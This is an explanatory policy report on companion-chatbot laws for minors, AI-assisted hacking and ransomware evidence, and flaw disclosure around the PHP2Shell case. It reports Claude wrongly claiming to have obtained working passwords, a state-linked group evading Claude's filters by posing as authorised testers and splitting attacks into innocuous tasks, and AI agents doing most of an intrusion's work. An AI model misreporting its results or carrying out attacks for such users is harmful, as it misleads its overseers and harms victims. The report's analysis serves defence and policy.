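Some legislators want to keep minors off companion chatbots altogether. In 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or sexual conversation. He feared the bill would amount to a total ban. New York's legislature passed a ban for under-18s in June 2026, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026).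 The ban needed the governor's signature to become law.

The GUARD Act would impose a similar ban across the United States. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in October 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026. The bill would also require every chatbot to disclose that it is not human and has no professional credentials. Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicited them to harm themselves, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026).

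The full Senate does not appear to have voted on the bill. In June the House passed a different package on children's online safety, which several senators called "toothless", and a Senate committee later approved four proposals of its own, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

No trial appears to have tested the effects of a ban by keeping teenagers off companion chatbots. The closest evidence is the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, in which loneliness fell slightly among adults who gave up AI for two weeks. Those adults used ChatGPT mainly for work and study.

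### Reporting and the right to sue

From July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The office will publish the figures, but they will be hard to interpret. If one company reports 50,000 referrals and another 5,000, the first may have more users, more users in distress or a more sensitive detector. The figures also leave out the cases companies missed. The independent audits that Adam's Law requires could be more informative if auditors send test conversations to the chatbot and count its failures.

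The FTC can demand this kind of information from companies anywhere in the country. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test companion chatbots, make money from engagement and limit harm to children. In this study, the FTC isn't accusing anyone of breaking the law. A similar FTC study of social media companies took almost four years.

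Under SB 243, anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general, who can seek up to $15,000 a day, according to Fenwick's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. Private suits can proceed even when state officials lack the time or will to act. A family can also base its suit on a specific failure, such as a missing crisis protocol, but must still show that it caused an injury.

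A company's terms of service may send such a claim to private arbitration. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) describes a November Senate hearing on the gaming platform Roblox, where the law professor Myriam Gilles argued that a right to sue means little if victims can't use it in open court. Hawley and Senator Richard Durbin have introduced a bill to stop companies from enforcing such terms when a minor is harmed online. The bill could matter as much to chatbot users as to Roblox players.

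### Rules in other countries

Australia regulates companion chatbots according to the content they can produce. Codes that took effect in March 2026 require companion services to check users' ages before giving access to sexual or self-harm material, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The codes do less to regulate affectionate chatbots that never discuss sex or self-harm.

China's internet regulator addressed dependence in draft rules published in December 2025. Under the draft, companies could not design chatbots with the goal of replacing human contact or inducing addiction. The draft required a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and a guardian's consent before a minor could use a chatbot for emotional companionship. If a user expressed a clear intention to commit suicide, a human employee had to take over the conversation.

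A human might well respond better than a model, but this could require a very large staff. OpenAI estimates that roughly 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a human spent 20 minutes with each of them, the company would need about 10,000 full-time staff.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. It also bans systems that manipulate people or exploit their age in ways likely to cause significant harm, but that harm could be hard to prove when someone loses friends gradually. In 2025 Italy's privacy regulator fined the company behind Replika €5 million under data protection law, partly because the chatbot lacked effective age checks. The European Parliament has called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions in a non-binding resolution.

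Britain's Online Safety Act was written mainly for services where users share material with each other, so a private conversation with a chatbot could fall outside it. Ministers promised in February 2026 to extend its duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Those duties would not cover much of what worries parents about companion chatbots, such as flattery, because it is legal.

### What companies changed

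Several companies acted before most of the laws took effect. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. In October, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November. It first limited these conversations to two hours a day, and it also added age checks. Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026. The companies faced lawsuits, bad publicity and new laws at once, so it is hard to say how much the laws contributed.

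Independent tests of the early safeguards found serious gaps. In October 2025 a Washington Post columnist bypassed ChatGPT's parental controls within minutes by logging out and opening a new account. Adam's Law should make that harder, because the company would also have to determine the age of whoever opened the new account. In November 2025, Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and a Stanford laboratory reported that leading chatbots handled explicit mentions of suicide fairly well in short exchanges but often missed other signs of mental illness in longer ones. Both tests are more than a year old, and the models have changed since.

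### Objections to the rules

Age checks burden adults, who must prove they aren't children. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and sexual lives, and an ID check could link those conversations to a legal name. In 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers may have obtained about 70,000 users' ID photos, which a contractor held for age-related appeals. California's device signal largely avoids this problem for apps because it reveals only an age bracket. For browsers, how much privacy users lose will depend on whether companies choose the cryptographic methods or ask for a passport.

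The rules may also restrict speech. Civil liberties and privacy groups say the GUARD Act is worded too broadly, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. The Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors in 2011, partly because research had not shown that the games caused harm, but in 2025 it upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check visitors' ages. Limits on sexual conversations with minors therefore look easier to defend than limits on flattery, and a total ban could be hardest because it would also block harmless conversations. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech.

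Restrictions could also take support away from people who have little else. A gay teenager with hostile parents may be safer confiding in a chatbot than in anyone at home. This is a good argument against bans, but a weaker one against rules that keep the chatbot available and stop it from acting as a lover or pleading with the user to stay. OpenAI supports Adam's Law partly because it preserves access to AI tools. If a company does cut users off, it should probably do so gradually, since people in Kirk and colleagues' trial became sadder as the end approached.

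In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) compares the new bills to earlier attempts to protect children from new technology and warns against "moral panic". The report favors parental controls, industry standards and narrow safeguards against documented harms. Earlier alarms justify some caution. In 1954 a Senate subcommittee held hearings on whether comic books caused juvenile delinquency, and the evidence later looked very weak. But a chatbot, unlike a comic book, can respond to a child's suicidal thoughts, and the experiments on manipulative farewells are stronger evidence than the critics of comics had. Parental controls protect only children whose parents know about the chatbot and set up the controls.

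Researchers may soon be able to test whether the rules help. Washington's law takes effect in January 2027 and neighbouring Idaho's in July, so for six months researchers could compare teenagers in the two states. The comparison will fail if companies make the same changes everywhere, as Character.AI did.

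## How attackers use AI to break into computer systems

AI-assisted hacking can hurt people who have never used AI. If a gang breaks into a chain of clinics, patients may lose their privacy or miss treatment, and they could not have prevented it from their own computers. The attackers may be criminals after money, governments after secrets or activists trying to expose their opponents, but most intrusions go through similar stages.

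| Stage | What the attacker does | What AI can now do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Looks for valuable data or weak defences | Gathers public information and ranks possible targets |
| Finding a weakness | Looks for a leaked password, a careless employee or faulty software | Searches huge amounts of code for leaks and flaws |
| Entry | Logs in with stolen details, tricks someone or exploits a flaw | Writes the messages and programs, and sometimes runs them |
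| Moving through the network | Reaches more machines and more powerful accounts | Works out how an unfamiliar network is arranged and issues commands |
| Theft or extortion | Copies data, locks systems or demands money | Sorts stolen files and drafts demands |

Attackers can choose how much control to give AI at each stage. They might ask a chatbot to explain an error message but do everything else themselves. They might tell an AI agent to carry out one task, then check the result before choosing the next. Or they might give the agent a goal, such as finding customer records, and leave it to work for hours.

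Criminals often end an attack by installing ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Many gangs also copy the files and threaten to publish them. *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees' homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,200 IT and security professionals whose organisations had suffered a ransomware attack. At 37% of the organisations, attackers had threatened employees' relatives or friends. A quarter of respondents said employees or their families had needed medical or psychological treatment because of threats.

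### From giving advice to running an attack

Anthropic provides some of the best evidence on how attackers use AI, because it can examine what they asked its Claude models to do. In August 2025 it reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude helped him get into networks, analysed stolen financial records to suggest how much each victim could pay, and wrote ransom notes, some demanding more than $500,000. The same report covered employment fraud and ransomware development, according to The Day After AI's *Anthropic Report Highlights AI Misuse in Cyber Extortion, Fraud and Ransomware* (2025).

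AI did more of the work in the espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed that November. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which targeted about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Claude carried out an estimated 80–90% of the hands-on work, while people stepped in for a few important decisions. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting having obtained passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

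Most people who misuse Claude for hacking don't run elaborate operations. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% of the account holders had used Claude to develop tools, mainly malicious software, and only 6.5% had used it to move through a network after getting in.

That was beginning to change by the end of the study. Requests for help finding accounts inside a network became 8.9% more common in the second half of the year, while requests for help developing tools became 12% less common. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%.

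The rating adds scores for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage, so it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They studied only accounts with enough evidence to analyse, so the percentages may not hold for everyone Anthropic banned, let alone for attackers who use other models.

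Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In most of its hacking cases, AI carried out or coordinated parts of the attack instead of just answering questions. A year earlier, Anthropic had described one espionage campaign that used AI this way, and it now found criminals and political activists doing the same. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such attacks are.

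In one case, AI agents did nearly all the work in an attack by criminals apparently linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money. The criminals broke into a company that supplies software over the internet and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, they also copied more than 2,100 sets of digital keys from more than 40 organisations. These keys can let an intruder into an account without a password.

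In another case, a French-speaking activist working alone targeted European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist tracked 42 organisations and got into at least 14. One theft yielded about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The activist combined stolen data with older leaks to build a service that let visitors search by name for people linked to a political movement. Anyone listed could face harassment, even if they had never heard of the organisation that lost their data.

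People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them. Giving AI more control also did not always lead to more damage. In another breach of a software supplier, the attackers used Claude more as an assistant, yet took data from thousands of customers. Anthropic also reports that people directed every step in several of the most serious intrusions.

### Cases from other investigators

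Anthropic can't see attacks that use other companies' models, or models that attackers run on their own machines. Government agencies and security firms find some of these attacks when they investigate break-ins.

In November 2026, CERT-In, the Indian government's computer emergency team, warned of AI-assisted attacks on financial firms and on companies that handle government-linked payments. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) explains that the attackers changed business records or approvals, then let the companies' own payment systems send the money, which the systems processed as ordinary payments.

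CERT-In said that AI tools had cut the time between entry and final impact in one campaign from days to a few hours. It did not disclose the total losses, but another Indian agency referred to "multi-crore" transactions, meaning tens of millions of rupees. Ten million rupees is a little over $100,000, so these were serious thefts, though small compared with the largest cyber thefts from banks.

Woollacott (2026), in *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities*, describes a campaign in which the ransomware group 3AM used AI to automate attacks on schools. Schools hold sensitive records about children and often have little money for computer security.

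### Counting published attacks

The security writer Daniel Miessler built a public tracker of AI-assisted hacking, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), to find out how much attackers were really using AI (Miessler, 2026, *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*). By 17 November 2026 it listed 289 published cases.

| Year | Published cases | Cases in which AI ran at least part of the attack |
|---|---|---|
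| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

The tracker grades the evidence that attackers used AI. It rates 146 cases as confirmed, which means the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator has said AI was involved and has evidence. In another 110 cases the evidence is strong but indirect, such as code that looks as if a language model wrote it. The remaining 33 are only suspected.

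The tracker's total includes deepfake frauds as well as break-ins. All five entries for 2023 involve fake voices or faces. One is the call to Jennifer DeStefano, which the tracker lists as suspected. The video call that cost Arup $25 million appears under 2024 as confirmed.

The number of cases also depends on who publishes what. Five of the 27 entries for 2024 come from one joint disclosure in February, in which OpenAI and Microsoft named five state-linked groups that had used ChatGPT. Only 57 of the 289 cases were reported by two or more independent publishers. The security company CrowdStrike also reported that AI-enabled attacks nearly doubled in a year (Palmer, 2026, *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*). But CrowdStrike, too, can count only the attacks in which it detects the use of AI.

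The share of cases in which AI ran part of the attack rose from none in 2024 to 16% in 2025 and 45% in 2026. This share is more informative than the total number of cases, because more publicity could increase the total without changing the share. Companies and journalists may prefer to write about the most autonomous attacks, which would exaggerate the trend, but they probably had the same preference in 2024.

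### The claim that AI is linked to 84% of ransomware attacks

A far larger figure appeared in an October 2026 CBS News headline, *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026). It comes from the same survey that asked about threats to employees' families, which the security company Semperis commissioned. Its *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026) describes 84% of attacks as having "weaponized AI in some way".

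That wording covers two kinds of attack. Of the victims surveyed, 40% said they had suffered an AI-based attack, and 44% said attackers had exploited their own AI agents or systems. Semperis may have added these to reach its 84% figure, though it doesn't explain the calculation in its public summary. If so, the AI belonged to the victim in more than half of the "linked" cases. A break-in through a company's customer-service chatbot would count as linked to AI even if the attacker used no AI himself.

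Victims also can't easily tell how an attacker worked. A locked file looks the same whether a person or a language model wrote the program that locked it. Semperis sells protection against these attacks, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The survey is reasonable evidence that many victims believe AI played some part, but it doesn't show how many of the attacks would have failed, or never happened, without AI.

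A similar figure from 2025 had even weaker evidence. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from MIT Sloan School of Management, stated that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. The researchers labelled eight criminal groups as AI users and counted all of their attacks, 2,272 out of 2,811, without finding AI in each one.

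With this method, the result depends heavily on a few labels. The group LockBit accounted for 815 attacks, so if its label alone were wrong, the share would fall from 81% to 52%. For another group, Akira, the paper cited a web page with a title describing the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", but a prediction about 2025 is poor evidence for attacks in the two previous years.

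MIT Sloan withdrew the paper after security researchers criticised it. Two of its four authors worked for Safe Security. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* adds that Safe Security funded the collaboration and had two MIT professors on its board.

Kevin Beaumont, one of the main critics of MIT Sloan's AI ransomware paper, wrote that people who investigate break-ins mostly see stolen passwords and devices with known, unpatched flaws. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* also quotes him as saying that generative AI ransomware "is not a thing". He was right about the paper, but that claim was too strong even in 2025, since Anthropic had already caught someone using Claude to develop ransomware.

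Other percentages have similar problems. In a survey by the security company Proofpoint, 65% of ransomware victims said AI had made the attack more effective, but their answers again depend on what they could see. *AI Enhanced Two Thirds of Ransomware Attacks* (Greenberg, 2026) reports a more modest conclusion from Ryan Kalember, Proofpoint's strategy chief, who said AI had improved the attacks that lead to ransomware, such as phishing, but had not fundamentally changed ransomware itself.

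The OECD's *AI-Driven Cybercrime Causes 389% Surge in Ransomware Victims* (2026), an AI-generated summary on its incident monitor, attributes a nearly fivefold increase in victims to criminals' AI tools. The security company Fortinet reported the increase, but the increase alone doesn't show that AI caused it. More gangs, different targets or better counting could also raise the number of reported victims.

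### What models can do in tests

Researchers can test AI models' hacking ability without waiting for investigators to catch an attacker. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that leading models could complete about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from about 10% in early 2024. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model to complete tasks that typically require an expert with more than ten years of experience. It estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete alone, measured by how long a person would take, was doubling roughly every eight months.

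In April 2026 the institute published results for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had not released to the public. The model completed 73% of the expert-level tasks. The institute also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first scouting to full control. It finished the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model averaged 16.

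Nobody at the simulated company was trying to stop the attack, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. A well-defended bank would be much harder to break into, but many small organisations have no one watching their networks either. Developers have released stronger models since April, so these results probably understate what AI can do now.

Most recorded attacks involve weaker models than the best ones in these tests. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Mythos or Fable models in the period its September report covers. The harm so far is therefore a poor guide to what attackers could do with the strongest models.

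### How much harm AI adds

AI can make hacking more harmful by increasing the number of attackers, the number of organisations worth attacking and the speed of each attack. The French-speaking activist's case is good evidence that AI can increase the number of attackers, since one person did work that would previously have taken a team. Miessler's tracker also lists two Japanese cases from 2025 in which teenagers reportedly used AI to write programs for breaking into companies, though it marks the AI use as only suspected.

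Other attackers were dangerous long before they had AI. ShinyHunters was known for large data thefts, and criminals could reach many victims through one supplier. In 2023 the ransomware group Clop exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, and stole data from more than 2,700 organisations. That is over ten times as many as in the breach that reached about 200 customers, and nobody has shown that Clop needed AI. In cases like these, AI may mainly save criminals time and wages.

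Cheaper attacks can create new victims. Suppose an intrusion costs $10,000 in skilled work and one victim in ten pays. The gang has to demand more than $100,000 from each victim to profit, so it will probably ignore a dental practice. If AI cuts the cost to $500, any ransom above $5,000 is profitable, and the dental practice becomes worth attacking. Shao (2026), in *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking*, draws the same implication from Anthropic's cases. The argument is plausible, but confirming it would require data on whether AI-assisted attacks hit smaller victims than other attacks do.

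Faster attacks give defenders less time to react. In one of Anthropic's cases, an attacker went from a single stolen digital key to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. If a school's only IT technician goes home at five, an attack that fast could be over before she gets back, whereas one that took three days, as such attacks used to, might set off an alarm she could act on the next morning.

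Most attackers still get in by familiar routes. In Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), victims named malicious email as the root cause of 26% of attacks and phishing as that of 24%. Software flaws accounted for 18%, down 14 percentage points in a year. The survey covered 2,158 organisations in 17 countries, according to Sophos' *79 percent ransomware attacks originate from compromised identities* (2026).

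That share would probably have risen if AI had already caused a surge in attacks on software flaws. But a share can fall while the number of attacks rises, and the survey took place in early 2026, before many of the strongest models came out. The return of email also doesn't show that AI is unimportant, because writing convincing emails is one of the things AI does best.

Familiar precautions still help because attackers who use AI still break in by familiar routes. Anthropic says none of the attacks in its September report depended on an entirely new technique. IBM (2026) found that attackers were using AI to speed up their research, while its own testers kept finding poorly protected passwords and badly configured software. Requiring a physical security key, for example, makes a stolen password much less useful to either a person or an AI agent.

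Ransomware may change more in the coming year than it has so far. Coker (2026) reports in *AI Set to Revolutionize Ransomware Following “Stagnant” Few Years* that Bob McArdle of the security company TrendAI predicts AI will make these attacks more dangerous and more profitable. Security companies benefit from such warnings, but the test results and the growing share of AI-assisted attacks support his prediction.

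Defenders can use the same abilities. The ShinyHunters affiliates searched 1.8 million phone apps for digital keys that developers had carelessly left in the code. A company can use AI to search its own apps first and remove any keys it finds. In August 2025, in the final of a contest run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The average cost was about $152 per task.

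Defenders have some advantages, since they can inspect their own code and networks before an attack. But an attacker needs only one way in, and a flaw that AI finds remains dangerous until someone fixes it. Large banks and software companies can pay for AI tools and for staff to act on the results. A school or dental practice depends mostly on its software suppliers to find and fix flaws, and may not know whether they have.

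## Limits on AI hacking tools and duties to fix flaws

Suppose someone asks an AI model to look for a way past the login page of a clinic's booking system. The clinic's technician could use the answer to fix the flaw, and a thief could use it to break in. Security researchers call this kind of skill "dual-use". A company could train its model to refuse all such requests, but then it would refuse the technician too, and the thief could try another model.

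Most of the measures below therefore try to identify who is asking an AI for help, give defenders a head start, or get flaws fixed sooner. Breaking into someone else's computer is already a crime in most countries, whatever tool the attacker uses. Companies set most of the controls on who can use AI for security work, and the legal duties mostly concern fixing and reporting flaws.

| Measure | Law or policy | Status |
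|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and banning accounts | Company policy | Routine at the large AI companies |
| Identity checks (OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber) | Company policy | Since February 2026 |
| Early access for chosen defenders (Anthropic's Project Glasswing) | Company policy | Since April 2026 |
| Keeping a flaw secret until a fix is ready | Custom and private agreement | Long-standing |
| Deadlines for US federal agencies to fix exploited flaws | Binding government order | In force |
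| Reporting exploited flaws (EU Cyber Resilience Act) | Law | Since September 2026 |
| Fixing flaws in products already sold (same Act) | Law | From December 2027 |

### Controlling who uses the models

AI companies usually catch misuse after it has begun. Automated filters flag suspicious requests, investigators review them, and the company bans the account, though the user can open another. Attackers can also get past the filters by lying. The state-sponsored group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 posed as a security firm running authorised tests and split its attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

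Identity checks make it harder for users to lie about who they are. Under Trusted Access for Cyber, security workers who verify their identity, or whose companies apply on their behalf, get fewer refusals when they ask for help with security work. Identity checks can't establish what someone intends, and in 2025 US prosecutors charged people from the security industry, including a ransomware negotiator, with carrying out ransomware attacks. But verification does leave a record of the user's name, which police can use if that user commits a crime.

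Anthropic was more restrictive with Claude Mythos Preview. Under Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It wanted them to find and fix flaws before attackers had equally capable tools.

None of these controls can stop someone who runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download and use without an account. The best open-weight models have usually been some months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions delay attackers more than they stop them. The value of that delay depends on how defenders use it, and users who never install security fixes gain nothing from it. If attackers get an equally good model nine months after defenders do, and software makers need three months to fix the flaws they find, users have six months to install the fixes.

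Open-weight models also help defenders. A hospital that can't send its code to an outside company can run one on its own machines, and a volunteer programmer can use one without waiting for approval. These uses are a good reason not to ban all open-weight models, but they don't show that publishing one as capable as Mythos would be safe.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of the websites whose server language is known, including those built with WordPress. In 2024 it had its first outside security audit in years. While fixing a problem the auditors had reported, a developer noticed signs of another. If a request used up PHP's memory allowance at a particular moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid.

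According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), nobody could show at the time how an attacker would exploit this, and every possible fix had drawbacks, such as breaking software built on PHP. The security team made decisions by consensus, and its work on a fix stalled and restarted for months. The foundation, a non-profit that funds work on PHP, calls the delay "a structural failure".

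AI made the problem urgent. On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began auditing PHP under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme. Twelve days later one of its researchers reported a way to run commands on a PHP server without logging in. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day, and the security firm Wiz reported more ways to attack it two weeks later. The flaw and a related one became known as PHP2Shell.

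*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that frontier AI found the problem before attackers did. That view leaves out the developer who had seen signs of it in 2024. The AI-assisted audits mainly helped by showing that the flaw was dangerous, which ended two years of hesitation. But if several teams could work this out within two weeks, attackers with similar tools might have done so too.

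PHP's developers spent the next ten weeks preparing fixes in secret. They shared the fixes with some large web hosts and software distributors, so that many websites would be safe before the public learned of the flaws. This practice is called coordinated disclosure.

The foundation released the fixes to everyone on 21 October, a day earlier than planned. The day before, someone using a pseudonym had leaked information about the flaws on an internet forum. Calif had also mistakenly published a video of its attack working, and copies kept circulating after it deleted the original, according to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. Early on 21 October, the foundation says, the security company Chainguard broke the agreement and released software containing the fix, which an attacker could compare with the old version to work out what had changed.

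Hundreds of websites went offline while their owners prepared to install the fixes. They included sites run by French public bodies, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and the University of Vienna (Poireault, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*).

### What attackers did

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and then millions.

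Few of these attempts are known to have worked. By 26 October a researcher had recorded 35 successes against decoy servers, but he had deliberately made them easy to attack, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The security company Palo Alto Networks had linked a break-in at a European government agency to the flaws, then withdrew the claim because it couldn't confirm how the attacker got in. Three days later another firm, GreyNoise, had counted at least six successful attacks.

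The most serious known case was a suspected Chinese campaign uncovered by the Israeli security firm Dream. The attacker started with a list of about 19,000 firewalls, devices meant to keep intruders out of a network, and narrowed it to 240 in four countries. The attacker compromised 24 firewalls, according to Greig (2026) in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*. On 22 of them, the attacker only left a way to get back in later. The other two appeared to belong to a network affiliated with the US government, and there the attacker stole passwords and a list of the organisation's users.

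The evidence that this attacker used AI is strong but indirect. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes nearly 40 scripts whose style suggested that a model had helped write them. Dream also found Claude Code on the attacker's machines, along with a hacking tool set up to use models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes Kimi. Claude Code can run on other companies' models, so its presence doesn't prove that the attacker used Claude. Even if Anthropic had banned the attacker, the Chinese models would still have been available.

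By 30 October attackers had broken into some Palo Alto Networks firewalls but had not compromised any WordPress sites, according to *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026). Some people in the industry had called the month "Black October". In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether they overreacted.

Quick patching probably prevented some break-ins, but it can't be the whole explanation, because millions of systems were still exposed. The flaws were also hard to exploit, and most attacks had to be tailored to the target. On 21 October, nobody could count on attacks being this difficult. The security firm Trail of Bits has since built an attack that its chief executive says works on standard server settings, though the firm has not published it. Given what they knew, most website owners could reasonably accept a few hours offline.

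In November, PHP's developers patched seven more critical flaws, one of which resulted from an incomplete PHP2Shell fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Website owners who had promptly installed the emergency fix in October had to update again.

### Whether disclosure helps attackers

The jump from thousands of attempts to millions shows that announcing a flaw draws attackers to it. AI makes this worse because a model can help an attacker study a fix and write a program to exploit systems that haven't installed it. Waiting a month to update is therefore riskier than it used to be.

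Keeping the flaw secret would not have solved the problem. Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt to exploit it on 17 October, three days before the forum leak, so somebody outside the trusted companies may already have known. Website owners also can't install a fix they don't know about. In 2024, when only PHP's developers knew about the problem, they didn't fix it. Many security researchers now set a deadline, often 90 days, after which they publish a flaw whether or not the maker has fixed it. PHP's developers took 71 days to fix this one after they had a working attack.

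Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, concludes that coordinated disclosure worked, because the flaws stayed largely secret and the expected wave of hacking didn't come. He also thinks the world was lucky that the flaws were so difficult to exploit. The process could be made safer, for example by giving fewer companies the fix in advance and denying future advance access to any that release it early.

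AI also gives software maintainers more reports to review. Between 1 July and 21 October, PHP's security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were duplicates, invalid or impossible to reproduce. The team uses AI to sort reports, but a person makes every decision. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the team as a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time. A programme that funds AI to find flaws will do less good unless it also funds people to repair them.

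### Whether small organisations get the benefit

A dental practice was never likely to get access to Mythos, but supporters of restricted access can fairly argue that it doesn't need access if someone audits its suppliers' software. PHP, for example, received both a Mythos scan and the Calif audit, although its security team is tiny. One repair to PHP can protect millions of websites, even if their owners have never heard of Project Glasswing.

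Protection often fails at the last step, installing the fix. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* that Justin Timothy of GuidePoint Security expects small and medium-sized businesses to suffer most from PHP2Shell, because large organisations have staff who patch immediately. PHP's developers also fix only recent versions. One analysis identified 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them using versions too old to receive a fix. The security company Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never get one.

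US law does little about this. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, added the flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 26 October and gave federal agencies three days to act. The order did not apply to schools, clinics or private companies.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act reaches further because it applies to companies that sell software and connected devices in the EU. Since 11 September 2026 they have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products, and send more details within 72 hours. For products sold from December 2027, they must also fix flaws throughout a support period, normally at least five years. Where suitable, products must install security updates automatically unless the user opts out. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

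These duties suit cases like the firewalls. The devices ran PHP 8.0, which PHP's developers no longer fix, and a clinic with such a firewall might not know that it contained PHP. Under the Act, the manufacturer would have to supply a fix during the support period. Automatic updates would then protect a clinic with no IT staff. The Act will do much less for equipment bought years earlier and still in use.

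Security experts objected in 2023 that the reporting duty would create a collection of unfixed flaws that spies or criminals could steal. The final law limits this danger by covering only flaws that someone is already exploiting and by letting authorities delay passing on the details. The Act also applies lighter rules to non-profits that support open-source software and exempts them from fines. That is sensible, since a fine would only leave them less money for repairs, but the Act doesn't make companies that profit from PHP pay for its upkeep.

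### Why hacking is hard to classify as a present or catastrophic risk

Banning nudify tools or refunding scam victims would do almost nothing to prevent a global catastrophe. Hacking is different because the same ability can cause harm on very different scales. A model that can find a way through a clinic's firewall could also look for a way through a power company's. If attackers cut off electricity across several countries for weeks in winter, large numbers of people could die.

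No obvious point separates ordinary crime from catastrophe. A 2025 California law on advanced AI counts a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight as a catastrophic risk if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Those thresholds are far below the tenth of humanity in Grey and Segerie's definition. Criminals have already caused losses above the law's $1 billion threshold, apparently without AI. A ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, a US payments company, cost its owner more than $2 billion in 2024.

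The precautions also overlap. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and the accompanying code of practice includes cyberattacks among them. A filter built to comply could also stop someone from using the model to rob a school. Fixing flaws in servers hinders ransomware gangs, governments preparing to sabotage rivals, and any AI system that tried to copy itself beyond its developers' control. It also helps protect AI companies from thieves who might steal a model's weights and run it without an account that the company could ban.

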